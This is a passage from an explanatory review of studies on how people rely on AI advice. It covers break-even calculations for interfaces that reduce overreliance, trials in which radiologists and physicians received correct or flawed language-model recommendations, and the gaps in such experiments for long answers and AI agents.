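Many of these experiments used an AI that was wrong about half the time, far more often than current models are on everyday questions. A high error rate lets researchers measure how people treat both right and wrong answers with fewer questions. To observe 200 responses to wrong answers, they need 400 questions if the AI is right half the time but 4,000 if it is right 95% of the time. However, the high error rate gives a misleading picture of whether a design would improve decisions overall, and Bo and colleagues say that their accuracy figures do not represent realistic use.

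For yes-or-no questions, a simple calculation shows when a design would help. Let *p* be the share of the AI's answers that are right. Users end up right when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one:

> accuracy = p × share of right answers accepted + (1 − p) × share of wrong answers rejected

Suppose a design lowers acceptance of wrong answers by *g* and acceptance of right answers by *l*. The first change adds (1 − p) × g to accuracy, and the second subtracts p × l:

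> change in accuracy = (1 − p) × g − p × l

The change is positive only if

> p < g ÷ (g + l)

With g = 0.20 and l = 0.10, the break-even point is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or two-thirds. Interface B in the opening example lowered accuracy because its AI was right 80% of the time, which is above that point. The table applies the same two rates to other levels of AI accuracy. Its last column shows how many times worse accepting a wrong answer must be than rejecting a right one for the design to break even.

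| AI's accuracy | Change in users' accuracy | Largest loss *l* that breaks even if *g* is 20 points | How much worse a wrong acceptance must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +5.0 points | 20 points | 0.5 times |
| 67% | 0 | 10 points | equally bad |
| 80% | −4.0 points | 5 points | 2 times |
| 90% | −7.0 points | 2.2 points | 4.5 times |
| 95% | −8.5 points | 1.1 points | 9.5 times |
| 99% | −9.7 points | 0.2 points | 49.5 times |

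A design that clearly helps in a laboratory where the AI is right half the time could therefore do harm in a product where it is right 95% of the time, even if users behave the same way. To avoid a net loss in correct decisions there, a design that lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 20 percentage points could lower acceptance of right answers by only about one point. Only a design that helps users distinguish right answers from wrong ones very accurately could do that.

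#### Questions with more than two options

With more than two options, the limit is stricter because a user who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. If *c* is the chance that they end up right, the break-even point becomes

> p < c × g ÷ (c × g + l)

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, participants who resisted wrong advice on the logic questions probably had the right answer only about four times in ten. At that rate, highlighting would break even with an AI that was right roughly one-third of the time, and the implicit answer with one that was right roughly half the time. If the questions had offered only two options, the break-even points would have been about 56% and 70%. The lower break-even points help explain why large reductions in overreliance did not raise accuracy even though half of the advice was wrong.

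#### Designs that raise agreement

An interface that increases reliance on the AI can also improve decisions when the AI is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right on 75% of trials, and the share of appropriate decisions rose from 61.8% with the simplest interface to 66.9% with the richest. The richer interfaces led people to follow the AI more often but not more selectively, which helped because the AI was usually right. Always following it would have produced 75% appropriate decisions, so participants did worse than that even with the best interface. If the AI had been right only half the time, a similar rise in agreement with both right and wrong advice would have brought no gain.

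*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates two reasons people lose accuracy when they use AI advice. They follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, and they fail to recognize when they should follow it. A warning or a delay can correct the overall rate, but if people already follow an accurate AI too rarely, making them more cautious increases the loss.

#### Unequal stakes

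Accuracy treats every error as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the design is worthwhile when

> k × (1 − p) × g > p × l

Suppose a pharmacist uses an AI to check doses, and the AI is right 99% of the time. Rejecting a right answer might lead to a needless phone call to the doctor, while accepting a wrong one could put a patient in hospital. The second error could easily do more than 50 times as much harm as the first, so a design that causes many needless calls could still be justified. For someone choosing a restaurant, the two errors are about equally bad, and the same design would be a nuisance. The formula leaves out the time users spend on the added step, which also counts against the design.

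The relevant accuracy is the model's accuracy on the answers where the design appears. A model that is right 95% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time on a certain kind of question. If a prompt appears only on those questions, the relevant accuracy is 60%, which is below the two-thirds limit.

The rates *g* and *l* will also change as models improve. People who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one, which could make a prompt less effective. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. But if people come to accept almost every answer, a design has more overreliance to reduce. Participants in experiments may be more wary than such users. Villavicencio and colleagues found that their participants were surprisingly aware that chatbots invent facts, and were willing to check answers even without an uncertainty display.

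### Doctors and flawed advice

Most participants in these experiments had no expertise in the subject. Experts have more knowledge to check an answer against, but they can still follow bad advice. In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated scans with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

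| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still incorrectly rated more than half of the scans that came with wrong suggestions.

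#### Training in AI literacy

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed up to six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical sources. The researchers gave one group unaltered, error-free recommendations and planted errors in three of the six recommendations for the other group.

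| | Error-free recommendations | Three flawed recommendations | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These figures are averages over all six cases. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the difference in those cases was about 28 points on the reasoning score and 37 points on the first-choice diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician, a journal's summary service for doctors, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

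The trial shows that a course in critical evaluation does not reliably protect doctors from errors in AI advice. It doesn't show how much the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the difference between the two groups may come from correct advice that one group missed rather than from harm done by the errors.

#### A traffic light for doctors

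Many of the same researchers then tested an interface safeguard in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two doctors trained in AI use evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

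Doctors with the safeguard scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the more promising results for an interface, because the safeguard improved expert performance instead of only reducing agreement with the AI. The result also fits the break-even argument, because a rating that differs from case to case can help doctors reject wrong advice and accept right advice.

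The published summary gives a single score for all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the doctors resisted more of the AI's errors, made better use of its correct advice, or both. The trial also combined the general accuracy figure with the traffic light, so either could have produced the benefit. Other models may also detect errors that researchers plant in one model's answer more easily than errors the models would make themselves. If all four models make the same error, the light could turn green beside a wrong diagnosis.

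#### Naturally occurring errors

In their 2026 study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues left the model's own errors in place. They had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from a written description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. In the table, the first item on the list counts as the model's diagnosis. Where the table gives a range, the rate depended on whether the explanation was correct.

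| | Diagnosis only | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Right diagnoses followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. The data support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list, which may have discouraged radiologists from considering other diagnoses. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare diagnosis.

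The model's accuracy also differed between the formats. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnoses were right, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. Excluding the other cases removed many where the format could have mattered most, so the two analyses do not settle how much the reasoning itself helped.

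Displayed reasoning made people more likely to accept wrong answers when they had no way to verify a solution, but it did not have this effect on radiologists, perhaps because they could compare the reasoning with the scans and their own training.

#### The cost of ignoring good advice

Underreliance can be the larger problem for experts. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access. A design that made the doctors more sceptical of the model could have reduced even the small benefit they got.

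An essay in the medical journal JAMA, reported by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people, it also does better than people and AI together. This conclusion depends on what people contribute, because someone who knows facts the model never received can still improve the result, while someone who only overrides right answers makes it worse.

#### Programmers

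Programmers, unlike most doctors, can often check an answer by running it, but they do not always review code carefully. Passi and colleagues cite a study in which college students accepted several wrong suggestions from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot without reviewing them properly. Vasconcelos and colleagues' highlighting experiment used only faulty code, so its results cannot be used to calculate a break-even point.

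### What the experiments leave out

#### Time and feedback

The median participant in Bo and colleagues' experiment finished in less than ten minutes. Studies this short cannot show whether people get used to a warning, learn where a system fails, or lose the skill they need to check its answers. Berger and colleagues found ten studies with feedback, but even among these, only three examined how people's use of the AI changed over the session.

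People get uneven feedback in ordinary use. A programmer may find out within seconds that code does not run, while a doctor may never hear that a patient went elsewhere and received another diagnosis. Berger and colleagues caution that people learn well only when feedback is accurate and prompt and when they can see features that predict the right answer. They also cite Hullman and colleagues, who argue that some experiments make human judgement look worse than it is, because even an ideal reasoner could not have worked out the right answer from the information provided.

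Many experiments also lack the pressures and resources of real work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis used written cases or structured tasks rather than conversations in which the doctor is still gathering information. Bo and colleagues' participants could not ask follow-up questions, and they could earn a bonus of at most 26 cents. They also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful.

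#### Long answers

Most experiments have studied short answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes that the studies of AI-assisted decisions that became common around 2020 typically used models that predict a single label. Welzel and Vincent note that research on overreliance has focused on multiple-choice decisions. Passi and colleagues point out that most studies assume each answer is known to be either entirely right or entirely wrong.

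A long answer does not fit these assumptions. Suppose a report contains 30 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that the whole report is right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The model is so accurate on individual claims that almost any general increase in caution would do harm, yet about one report in four contains an error, so a careful review could be well worth the time. The result of the break-even calculation depends on whether the user accepts or rejects each claim or the whole report, and a reader may keep most of a report while correcting two sentences.

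#### Work that nobody reads in full

The usual measures are even harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps. An agent asked to reorganise a company's customer records might make thousands of changes and return a one-page summary. A user who approves the summary has accepted all the changes without seeing most of them. The sequential design is of little use here, because having the user do the task alone first would defeat the purpose of the agent. Highlights and citations in the summary can't draw attention to mistakes that the summary leaves out.

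Ghosh and colleagues' study of AI-written plans comes closest to this situation, but its participants could read every plan and draft. A test with agents could adapt Liu and colleagues' method of planting errors and counting how many remain in the finished work. It would need to plant some of them in steps the summary leaves out, and also count the correct changes that users undo.
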